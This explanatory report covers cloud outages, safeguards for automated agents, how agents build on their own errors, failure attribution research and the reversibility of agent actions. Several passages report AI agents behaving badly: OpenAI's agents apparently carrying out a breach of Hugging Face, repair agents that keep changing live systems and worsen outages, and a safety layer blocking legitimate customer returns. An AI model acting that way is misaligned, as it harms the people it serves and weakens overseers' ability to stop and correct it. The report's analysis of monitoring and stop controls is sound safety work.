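Everything that needed DynamoDB failed at once, so engineers noticed almost immediately. They identified the cause by 12:38 a.m., after 50 minutes, and restored the directory at 2:25 a.m. But the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, had gradually lost contact with the physical machines it managed. When it tried to reconnect to all of them, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several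 remedies before they slowed the incoming work and restarted some of the managing computers at 4:14 a.m.

A safeguard in Amazon's load balancers then caused further trouble. Load balancers share traffic among servers and stop using any server that fails a health check. New servers were coming into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy servers could fail the check, and the software kept removing usable capacity and putting it back. Monitoring detected this at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36. AWS later planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove. It also disabled the address-updating programs worldwide until it could fix them.

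### The outages of November 2026

Over a few days in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, Apple and several banks, and many people online blamed AI agents. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing. But the organisations blamed technical faults. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase cited an internal software bug, United a technology problem, and the FAA a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the FAA's failure led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, while United's lasted half an hour.

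Microsoft gave the fullest explanation and explicitly ruled out AI as a cause. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes the company calling its outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) also reports that it ruled out AI tools. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) gives the incident number, MO1550821, which customers can use to find Microsoft's report in the Microsoft 365 admin centre.

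The fault was in an update Microsoft had made in July to its gateway servers, which route traffic to its online services. Microsoft had released the update in stages over several weeks, and it caused no trouble for more than three months. In ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna says testing missed the fault because it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested older machines with fewer.

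At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Microsoft moved traffic for Teams, its chat and meeting service, to the gateway that also handles Exchange Online, its email service. About 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. When demand peaked in North America, an older fault made servers freeze. Microsoft's software sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which also froze. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Barriers meant to keep the failure within one group of servers did not work.

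Monitoring seems to have worked in the Microsoft 365 outage. An automatic system detected rising connection problems at about 16:03 UTC, if the 10:03 in IT Masters Mag's *Reporte caída de Microsoft 365* (2026) is Mexico City time. Microsoft dates the start of the outage to 16:20. But engineers took until 19:20 to establish that they were short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, until 16:10 the next day.

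Repair took much of that time. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old. Engineers had to disconnect each server, restart it, install a correction, restart it again and put it back into service. Servers that returned too early froze again under the backlog of traffic. Microsoft found no permanently lost business emails, but some British hospitals cancelled operations and went back to paper records.

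AI may have contributed indirectly to other outages. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner said that botched security patches had caused the banking outages and a failure of the National Security Agency's internal network (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). AI models are finding software flaws quickly, and companies are hurrying to patch them before attackers exploit them. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, doubts even this connection. She told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures are decades old.

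None of these organisations described an agent taking a wrong action. It is also unclear whether outages have become more common. Downdetector, which tracks outages, received nearly 6 million US problem reports in one week, its highest weekly total in a year, but it counted only three major outages in 30 days, compared with a typical five.

### Four ways to limit the damage

Four safeguards affect exposure time in different ways. A staged release applies a change to a few copies first, and to the rest only if all goes well. A rate limit caps how much copies may do in a given time. A circuit breaker is a program that halts work when a measurement crosses a threshold. A stop control lets a person halt every copy at once.

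| Control | What triggers it | What it does to exposure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | A bad result in an early stage | Lets detection happen while few copies have the fault | Early stages lack the conditions that set off the fault |
| Rate limit | Activity reaches the cap | Shortens no part, but reduces the damage per minute | The error occurs at a normal pace, or many copies each stay below their own cap |
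| Circuit breaker | A measurement crosses a threshold | Removes the wait for a human decision, and often for a diagnosis | The measurement looks normal, or changes for a harmless reason |
| Stop control | A person uses it | Shortens the time for the stop to take effect | Nobody dares to use it, or some copies are out of its reach |

Suppose the company rewrites its invoice agents' instructions and accidentally deletes a line about currency. It gives the new instructions to 2 agents for an hour, then to 20 for two hours, and finally to all 200. In the first hour, the two agents enter 240 invoices and get 12 wrong. A clerk compares a random sample of 60 entries with the original invoices. The sample has about a 97% chance of including at least one wrong entry.

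If the clerk notices only 60% of the wrong entries in the sample, Panko's average for people inspecting spreadsheets, the chance of catching the problem is about 86%. If the clerk catches it, the company has 12 entries to repair, compared with 1,200 if it had changed all 200 agents at once and caught the mistake after the same hour. If the clerk misses it, the next stage adds another 240 wrong entries.

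Stages have to be longer to catch rarer errors. For a 95% chance of including at least one case of an error that affects a share f of cases, a sample needs about 3/f cases. The misread Canadian and Australian dollars affect 0.5% of invoices, so the sample needs about 600 invoices, more than the two agents process in an hour. Somebody also has to be able to recognise the error during the stage. Here they can do that by comparing entries with the original invoices, but not by waiting for suppliers to complain.

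A staged release would very probably have limited the CrowdStrike failure, because the faulty file crashed computers almost immediately. CrowdStrike had released new versions of its main software in stages, but not these small files, which it uses to respond quickly to new attacks. It now sends them to successively larger groups of computers and gathers data from each group before continuing. The Microsoft fault got through a staged release because it appeared only under heavy traffic on newer machines. Those conditions arose in November, so waiting longer in July would not have exposed it. Staging also delays urgent changes, so a company patching a flaw that attackers already know about has to weigh the risk of releasing a faulty patch against the risk of waiting.

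Rate limits work well against errors that multiply activity. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. A cap of, say, 1,000 small orders for each customer order would have caught the error that turned 212 orders into millions. But the invoice agents make currency mistakes at the same pace as correct entries, so any cap low enough to prevent the mistakes would also delay ordinary work.

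A circuit breaker could stop the invoice agents much sooner. If older records show that 5% of invoices are in dollars, a program could halt all the agents after 300 consecutive entries with no dollars among them. At 24,000 entries an hour, that would take 45 seconds, and the agents would make about 15 mistakes in that time. The rule would cause a false alarm about once in 500 working days. A threshold of 200 entries would stop the agents after 30 seconds but cause a false alarm about every three days, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

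This example assumes that invoices arrive in random order. A large batch from one French supplier would set off a false alarm. The example also assumes that someone thought to measure currency, and a company that had thought about currency would probably have mentioned it in the instructions. Broad measurements are more likely to catch a problem nobody anticipated. For example, a company could compare the mix of currencies, amounts and suppliers in the agents' entries with last month's.

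Safeguards can also fail when a system returns a wrong answer that looks valid. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the DynamoDB outage, the system responded with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers, who couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours.

Stop controls should depend as little as possible on the system they are meant to stop. A stop button inside the agents' own management software is of little use when that software has failed. Stop controls also have to reach work that the agents have already passed on, since a bank will still make a scheduled payment after the agent that scheduled it has stopped.

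### Why people are poor monitors of fast systems

Stop controls need a person who is watching, and people do this badly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on attention research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Reliable automation makes this worse because there is less to see. Operators who seldom run a process by hand also lose practice, yet they have to take over just when something unusual happens.

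Bainbridge also pointed out that companies often automate decisions because computers make them faster or better than people can, so a person can't check each one as it happens. Someone who reads an invoice entry every 10 seconds gets through 360 an hour, so checking everything the 200 agents enter would take 67 such readers. Approval prompts, which ask a person to allow each action, are also limited by how fast people can review.

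She also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. Microsoft's software did something similar when it moved traffic away from failed servers. That may partly explain why engineers took three hours to see that the servers were the problem.

Automated monitoring that alerts people to problems shortens exposure only if a particular person is responsible for reading the alerts and has permission to act on them. Knight's 97 emails were accurate, arrived up to 89 minutes before the market opened, and named the function that was about to fail, but they did not prevent the failure. Where a wrong action costs millions a minute, waiting for a person to respond is too slow, so a program has to stop the action.

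### Agents as repairers

Companies might shorten exposure by using agents to handle outages. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on this idea, argues that agents can already do most of the work of on-call engineers, who get up at night when a system fails. An agent would investigate first, fix what it could and call a person only for something new, "with the evidence already assembled" (quoted in Hochstein, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, 2026). The timing of past incidents gives some support for this. An agent that read every message as it arrived might well have acted on Knight's emails before the market opened, or found DynamoDB's empty directory entry in less than 50 minutes.

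Hochstein, who writes about software failures, agrees that agents will fix many outages but expects them to cause some very unusual ones. To make repairs, agents need permission to change live systems without asking. They are also extremely complex, which helps them handle many kinds of fault but makes their failures hard for people to understand. Tane expects an agent to call a person when it meets a fault it can't handle, but Hochstein fears that it will keep trying and make things worse. Engineers would then have to work out both the original fault and everything the agents had done since, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

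Hochstein expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable, and cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In its incident report, OpenAI dates the attack to 11 to 13 July and says it found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

People make failed repairs too, as Knight's staff did with the seven good servers, and AWS's engineers have already had to contend with conventional automation that kept removing working capacity. The dispute is about how often agents would make an outage worse, and by how much. Suppose people resolve each of 100 outages a year in one hour, while agents would resolve 95 of them in five minutes each and make the other five worse. The agents would still reduce the total time lost unless those five lasted more than about 18 hours each, on average.

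That comparison makes the agents look too good, because one outage of 18 hours can do far more harm than 18 outages of an hour. Hospitals can usually wait an hour for their email, but not a day. To limit this harm, a company could use a separate program to withdraw the agents' permissions after 15 minutes without success and call an engineer. Even if the agents' failed attempts meant that the engineer then needed three hours instead of one, the 100 outages would take about 24 hours in total instead of 100. The cutoff works only if the separate program can tell that a repair has failed. If the agent gets the service running again but with wrong data, the outage appears to be over, and a new exposure time begins while nobody is looking for the error.

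## Why agents keep building on a mistake

Stopping an agent does not remove the notes and files it has already written. Later sessions and other agents may treat them as fact, so a mistake can keep causing errors long after the agent that made it has stopped.

Suppose an agent that looks after customer accounts gets an email from Berg Ltd, customer 40172, asking for monthly invoices. The agent miscopies the number as 40127. If no customer had that number, the accounting software would return an error message and the agent would probably look again. But 40127 belongs to another firm, so the software returns that firm's record and the agent carries on.

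| Where the error goes | What the agent writes | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | "Berg Ltd is customer 40127." | Remove the line or start a new session |
| Plan | "Switch 40127 to monthly invoices, then confirm by email." | Write a new plan from the email |
| Code | A program that bills 40127 on the first of each month | Change the program and deal with the invoices it has sent |
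| Summary | "Berg Ltd moved to monthly invoices. Credit limit 5,000 euros." | Write a new summary from the sources |
| Stored memory | "Berg Ltd has a credit limit of 5,000 euros." | Find the record and correct it |

At each stage the agent relies on what it has already written instead of rereading the email. Summarizing hides the error more than any other stage. On a long job, the software replaces older parts of the context with a summary so that the rest will fit. Here the summary leaves out the email and the wrong number but keeps the credit limit, which the agent read in the other firm's record. The agent's memory is a store of notes that the software searches in later sessions, adding the best matches to the context. When Berg Ltd orders goods for 8,000 euros two months later, the agent retrieves the note about the credit limit and refuses the order.

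*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes similar risks. Condensing notes can delete the exact identifier that a later action needs, and an old summary can override newer evidence because the search ranks it higher.

Suppose a clerk spots the wrong number in the agent's first note and corrects it. The program still bills the other firm, and Berg Ltd still has the wrong credit limit. Searching for 40127 would find the program but miss the memory record, which doesn't contain the number. It would also return the other firm's genuine records, which nobody should change. If the error has led to 12 wrong records and the clerk has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them is 0.9¹², or 28%. A single missed record can bring the error back, because the agent may retrieve it and base new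 records on it.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites results from ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents repair several bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state each time, but 36.5% when the agents inherited the code as earlier repairs had left it. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

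### Whether a model notices its own mistake

An agent could in principle catch the wrong number by rereading its work, but early research on this was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse.

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to recognise it, or able to recognise it but not prompted to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same wrong statement in two places. In one version the user's message contained the error. In the other, the error was at the start of the model's own answer, and the model had to continue from there. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right final answer:

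**blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)**

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that level, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of identical errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were able to correct many of the errors they had otherwise left in place.

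Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example conversations, the median answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 and 170 such words. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

Natural errors are much harder for models to catch than planted ones, so agents may not be able to fix most of their mistakes by treating their own work as someone else's. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known the right answer to many of the others.

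A 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, supports the idea that a model's readiness to correct a claim depends on who appears to have written it. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, the researchers moved wrong claims in maths and logic problems, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to a user's message, a tool's reply or a memory record. Models then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. This is somewhat encouraging for stored memory, since a model may question a retrieved note more readily than its own last sentence. But a model can check a maths claim by doing the calculation, while a false record such as "Berg Ltd is customer 40127" contains no visible sign of the error.

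Reasoning models should have a smaller blind spot if Tsui is right about the cause. Outsiders can't easily test this on the leading models, because the experiment requires writing the beginning of the model's answer, which most companies don't let users do. Even Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models Tsui could test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

### Feedback from outside the model

A failed test gives an agent new evidence that its work is wrong, which rereading can't provide. Without such evidence, failure can be very hard to detect. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. The benchmark judges success by the final state of the customer database, regardless of what the agent told the customer. A language model given only the transcripts called 99% of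 the runs failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating failures from successes. That was one fairly small model with one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif also cite a study by Laksh Advani that tried five judge models with five prompting strategies on a newer version of the benchmark. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Outside feedback helps an agent catch a mistake only if the feedback doesn't rest on the same wrong premise. Suppose the agent tests its billing program by checking that customer 40127 will receive an invoice on the first of the month. The test can pass even if the agent has chosen the wrong customer's account. A test that starts from the customer's email and checks that the name on the account matches the sender could catch that mistake.

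The timing of the feedback matters too. If the check runs before the agent writes its summary, the agent has only one line to correct, but if the first feedback is a complaint from Berg Ltd about a refused order, somebody has to find everything the agent has written since the mistake.

### When agents copy their own past work

Some memory systems store complete records of past tasks as well as facts. When a new task comes in, the software finds similar old ones and shows the agent how it handled them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that agents tend to imitate these records closely, including their errors. If the system also stores the new result, the next search can find two wrong examples instead of one.

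Xiong and colleagues tested two ways to limit this. Selective addition stores a record only if it passes a check, and selective deletion removes records that later seem unhelpful. Using both worked better than letting the memory grow unchecked.

The benefit of selective addition depends on how many errors the check catches. Suppose 10% of completed tasks contain an error, and the check accepts all the correct ones. If it rejects 90% of the wrong ones, about 1.1% of stored records will be wrong. If the checker is a copy of the same model and misses 64% of the errors, like the correlated reviewer in the earlier example, about 6.6% will be wrong. Selective deletion also needs outside feedback, because a company can't judge whether an old record led to bad results without knowing which results were bad.

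Deleting a bad record also leaves the decisions that relied on it unchanged. To repair those, the company has to know which actions used the record, and memory systems seldom track this. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects, and found more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling or repairing it. For example, researchers study how to revise a record but pay little attention to passing the revision on to whatever depends on it. According to the survey, rollback is the rarest capability.

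Part of the reason is probably that agents used to start every task afresh, so there was nothing to trace. Most tests of memory then measured whether an agent could recall the right fact or give the right answer. A system can score perfectly on such a test without recording where a fact came from or what the agent did with it. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a test that also scores whether a system can change and repair what it has stored.

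For Berg Ltd, the software would have to log each time it retrieved the note about the credit limit, together with the action that followed. The log would list every decision the note might have affected, but a retrieved note doesn't always influence what a model does, so somebody would still have to check which decisions it did affect.

### Does a late correction meet more resistance?

Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to correct as agents build on them, an effect they call consensus inertia. Early in a software project, a correction contradicts only one statement, but later it contradicts a design, the code written to that design and the tests written for that code, all of which agree with each other. The argument seems plausible, but their measurement doesn't test it.

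The researchers intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 of a team's work and counted an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 "polluted rounds" respectively. This metric measures how much wrong material the agents had produced before the intervention, so it rises with delay almost by definition, however easy the error is to correct. An error that polluted every round from the first would produce 1, 3 and 5 polluted rounds before those steps. The measured average for step 6 is below 5, so the error may not have affected every round. The three figures are also harder to compare because the researchers addressed the corrections at steps 2 and 6 to the architect agent but the one at step 4 to the tester.

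Researchers could measure resistance to correction by planting the same error in many runs, then giving the same agent an identically worded correction at step 2, 4 or 6. Every run would continue for the same number of steps after the correction. The researchers would record how many of those steps still relied on the error, how often the final result was free of it, and how much work the repair took. If late corrections failed more often than early ones, that would be evidence of inertia.

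Such an experiment still couldn't explain the inertia, because by step 6 the agents have both read more wrong text and built more wrong files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a way to isolate the effect of the text. Researchers freeze a run partway through, with all its files and data, change only the history that the agent sees, and let the run continue. One copy could get the real history, and another could get a history of the same length without the error. But if the error has also damaged the files, a clean history no longer matches them. To measure the error's full effect, they would have to restart from before the error or repair the files too.

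Freezing a run is hard because the saved state can leave out something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states from 24 points in a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases with a 5% failure rate, and in 20 of 24 with a 20% rate. The saved state had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, so different tool calls failed after the restart. Saving that position too made the restored runs match the original. Copies restored from the same state all agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The final results were the same in every case, but the test used a fixed program in place of an agent, and a language model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure.

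### Finding the first wrong step

The agent's visible mistake, refusing Berg Ltd's order, comes two months and several documents after the miscopied number. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that the consequences of an agent's early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can trace failures back to their source. It contains 184 records of failed tasks from 127 teams of agents. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling these errors, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

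The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for finding the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time. GPT-4o was better at identifying the agent when it read the whole record at once, and usually better at finding the step when it read one step at a time. On the longest records, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. But taking the long records together, every method correctly identified which agent was most often to blame, which could help a company decide what to fix first.

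Later results are much better, though still far from reliable. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several recent models. Opus 5 named the agent at fault in 67% of the short records and 82% of the long ones. The table compares accuracy at finding the exact step.

| Method | Short records | Long records |
|---|---|---|
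| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| Always the first step (short) or the last (long) | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, 2025 | 20% | 8% |
| Best published results listed by Naagarajan and Streif | 52% | 28% |
| Best recent models tested by Zheng and colleagues | 52% | 39% |

The percentages in the last row imply that Zheng and colleagues used only about 63 short records and 28 long ones. In that case, 39% is 11 correct answers out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 58%. The rows also don't all use the same records, so small differences between them mean little.

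Smaller models may hold more information about where a mistake is than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that seven small open models compute internally as they process a record. The classifiers found the wrong step in 37% to 48% of the short records, compared with 11% to 24% for the same models using the best prompts. But the classifiers were trained on labelled records from the same benchmark, so they may partly have learned where in a record the labelled step tends to be.

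Some failures may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer service tasks, looking for an action that made success impossible. They found one in only 66 tasks (11%). In most of the rest, the agent had given up, and the researchers labeled the point where it did so by convention. As a result, in one set of shop tasks, a rule that always picks the last step matches the label 96% of the time. The share of failures with an action that made success impossible varies a lot, and in one set of telecom tasks it was 87%.

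People can also disagree about which step to blame. Suppose a reviewing agent should have compared the customer number with the email but didn't. Zhang and colleagues' definition picks the step where the first agent miscopied the number. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the reviewer, because the team could still have recovered until the review failed. Blaming the reviewer makes sense when a company is deciding how to improve its checks. To repair the damage, though, the company needs to know where the number first went wrong, because everything the agents wrote between that step and the review may be wrong too.

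### What provenance records add

A provenance record lists where a piece of information came from, when the agent got it, and what has happened to it since. For the note about Berg Ltd's credit limit, it might show that the figure came from the account record of customer 40127 on 3 March and reached memory through a summary. Anyone who compared that entry with the original email would see the wrong number immediately.

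Many logs keep only what the agents wrote, which is often too little to explain a failure. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures from three systems, with complete records of what each agent received and produced. They then hid parts of these records from the model that was searching for the mistaken step.

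| What the model could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, task details and system settings | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

The inputs helped more than the settings, and combining the two helped most. Letting the model rerun parts of the task to test suspected errors raised its accuracy at finding the faulty step to 33%. In these tests, the model was given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy was 26% with complete records and 28% when it could also rerun parts of the task.

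Complete records therefore nearly double the chance of finding the wrong step, but the search still fails about two times in three. Links between the records could help with the rest of the repair. Once the clerk knows that the agent read the wrong account on 3 March, a program can follow the links forward and list every plan, summary and memory record that came from that reading. The list would include the credit limit note, even though it doesn't contain the number 40127, and would leave out the other firm's genuine records. The lineage graph does something similar for messages between agents, and Xie and colleagues say their program can also build the graph afterwards from saved messages.

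The difficult part is deciding which links to record. Software can easily record which account a tool call opened, but it can't tell which of 50 documents in the context influenced a particular sentence in a summary. If the agent names its own sources, it may leave one out or name the wrong one. Linking each summary to everything in the agent's context is safer, but a clerk who follows those links will have to recheck many correct records.

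## Which actions can be undone

Once the clerk has a list of everything that came from reading the wrong account, someone has to undo each item. Correcting the memory record takes a minute. The invoices that the billing program sent to the other firm need credit notes and probably an apology. If Berg Ltd bought its goods elsewhere after the agent refused its order, correcting the records will not recover the sale.

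*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) separates an agent's internal state from the state of the world. The internal state is the agent's context and whatever it has inferred so far, and the software can always roll this back to an earlier point. The state of the world includes files, bookings, payments and other people's inboxes, and only some of it can be restored. Deleting "Berg Ltd is customer 40127" from the context stops the agent from reading that line again, but it doesn't recall an invoice already sent.

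A more capable model takes fewer wrong actions, but it can't undo an action such as sending an email. Zhai and colleagues conclude that companies have to change the tools, for example by adding a cancel function, or move the irreversible steps later in the job.

Their four classes of action are idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. "Idempotent" is confusing here, because they use it for actions that change nothing in the world, such as reading a file. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense, since a second deletion changes nothing, yet it may be impossible to undo.

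Zhai and colleagues also calculate a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with eight such tools out of ten has a ratio of 0.8. They infer that at least 20% of its actions will, on average, be hard or impossible to undo. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. An agent might read 95 documents for every five payments it makes, in which case far fewer of its actions would be hard or impossible to undo than its list of tools suggests.

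### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a finer scale of five classes, each with a suggested rule for when an agent may act alone. The examples in the table apply the scale to the invoice company.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Read an invoice | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
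| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Order paper that the seller lets buyers cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Remove a colleague's access to the accounts | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Email the customer list to a stranger | Never act without authorisation |

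One tool can belong to several classes, depending on what the agent asks it to do. A tool for editing files, for example, may also offer a preview that changes nothing. A call with several effects takes the class of the effect that is hardest to undo, and the program treats any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. Exceptions have to be narrow, because even a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data, can call a function that changes data.

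Exact restoration, the test for R1, has three conditions:

- Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or the person it acts for, already has permission to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent wrongly changes a supplier's currency from dollars to euros. The software's change history shows the old value, so whoever finds the mistake knows what to restore. If only a manager can edit supplier records, anyone else has to ask a manager to make the correction. If the bank paid the supplier overnight, correcting the record won't reverse the payment.

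Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They labelled 333 of the tools as having no effect. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 restorable. These figures don't show how often agents use each tool.

The labels are also drafts that the researchers wrote with AI's help. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 were higher, meaning harder to undo. This was hardly an independent check, because Sufi is one of the two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions.

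The match rate of about half understates agreement across the full list because the review deliberately included every tool in the two rarest classes. Weighting each class by its share of the list raises the rate to roughly 74%. Sufi agreed with 28 of 34 no-effect labels and 30 of 34 irreversible ones, but with only one of the 31 restorable labels, and moved the other 30 to classes where the agent has to ask first. The no-effect and irreversible labels therefore seem fairly stable, but the line between acting alone and asking first does not. Some of the disagreement arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether an automatic notification counts as an outsider seeing the change.

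### When restoring the old state destroys new work

Saving a copy of a file before an agent edits it seems to make the file easy to restore. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small artificial files that an agent edited and, in some cases, a colleague then edited too. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restores the saved copy even if the file has changed since the agent's edit. The second restores it only if the file has not changed since then. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's change.

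| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only an untouched file | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Works | Works | Works |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

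All four versions of the file gave the same results. A test that only compared the file with its earlier state would have counted the first method as a success every time, even when it destroyed the colleague's work. Leaving the file alone avoids that loss, but the agent's mistake remains until a person fixes it.

Restoring an earlier state can lose much more than a paragraph of correct work. When the accounting software accepted the wrong currency for 15 working days, the agents made 144,580 wrong entries. Restoring the accounts to their state before the fault would remove all of those, along with about 2.7 million correct entries.

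Undo commands can also remove the wrong thing. Programmers use Git to save successive versions of their code. In one test, the agent saved a version and then a colleague saved another. The standard command for going back one version removed the colleague's version and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. In another test, the agent saved its version while Git was in the middle of merging two lines of work. The documented undo restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

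The database tests had similar results. When an agent created a table, deleting the table normally undid the change. But if a colleague had added a row in the meantime, deleting the table erased that row too, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. The database's rollback command could not undo a mistaken update, because the tool had already committed the change by the time it responded.

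A conditional correction did work. For the supplier, that would be a command like "change the currency back to dollars, but only if it is still euros." It needs a saved copy of the old value. In the tests, it left later changes to other rows intact and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and where the draft was written. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

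These experiments show that common undo methods can fail, but not how often, because the researchers chose cases likely to reveal problems and used only two or four versions of each. In the file, Git and database tests, the later edits also came one after another, so they don't show what happens when a colleague edits a file while the software is restoring it.

### Searching for a way back before acting

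Fixed labels can't tell whether an undo is available right now. A program called POLAR, which Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built for agents that serve customers, tries to find out before each action. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR reads the current state of the database and searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change. It scores each step from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets its lowest score:

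**score of the sequence = lowest score of any step**

A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores close to 1. A step that only compensates loses part of its score for the remaining cost, such as a cancellation fee. A step with an effect outside the system scores 0. POLAR blocks the action if it can't find a complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Scoring a plan by its lowest-scoring step means that a single irreversible step blocks the whole plan, which is sensible. But the number of steps doesn't affect the score, so a plan of ten steps that each score 0.9 also scores 0.9. If 0.9 were the chance that each step works, and the steps were independent, all ten would work only 35% of the time.

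Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. POLAR raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points out of 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. Results were worse in retail, where gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked its attempts to process returned goods 150 times, although a return may be hard to reverse and still be what the customer asked for.

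POLAR's search for undo sequences may not explain the gains. In another airline test, the researchers removed every rule except those for exact inverses. The airline rules included none of those, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The model still gained 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 it gained with the full set of rules. A weak model probably makes so many wrong changes that blocking nearly every change improves its score. POLAR also never carried out the undo sequences it found, so the tests don't establish whether they would have worked.

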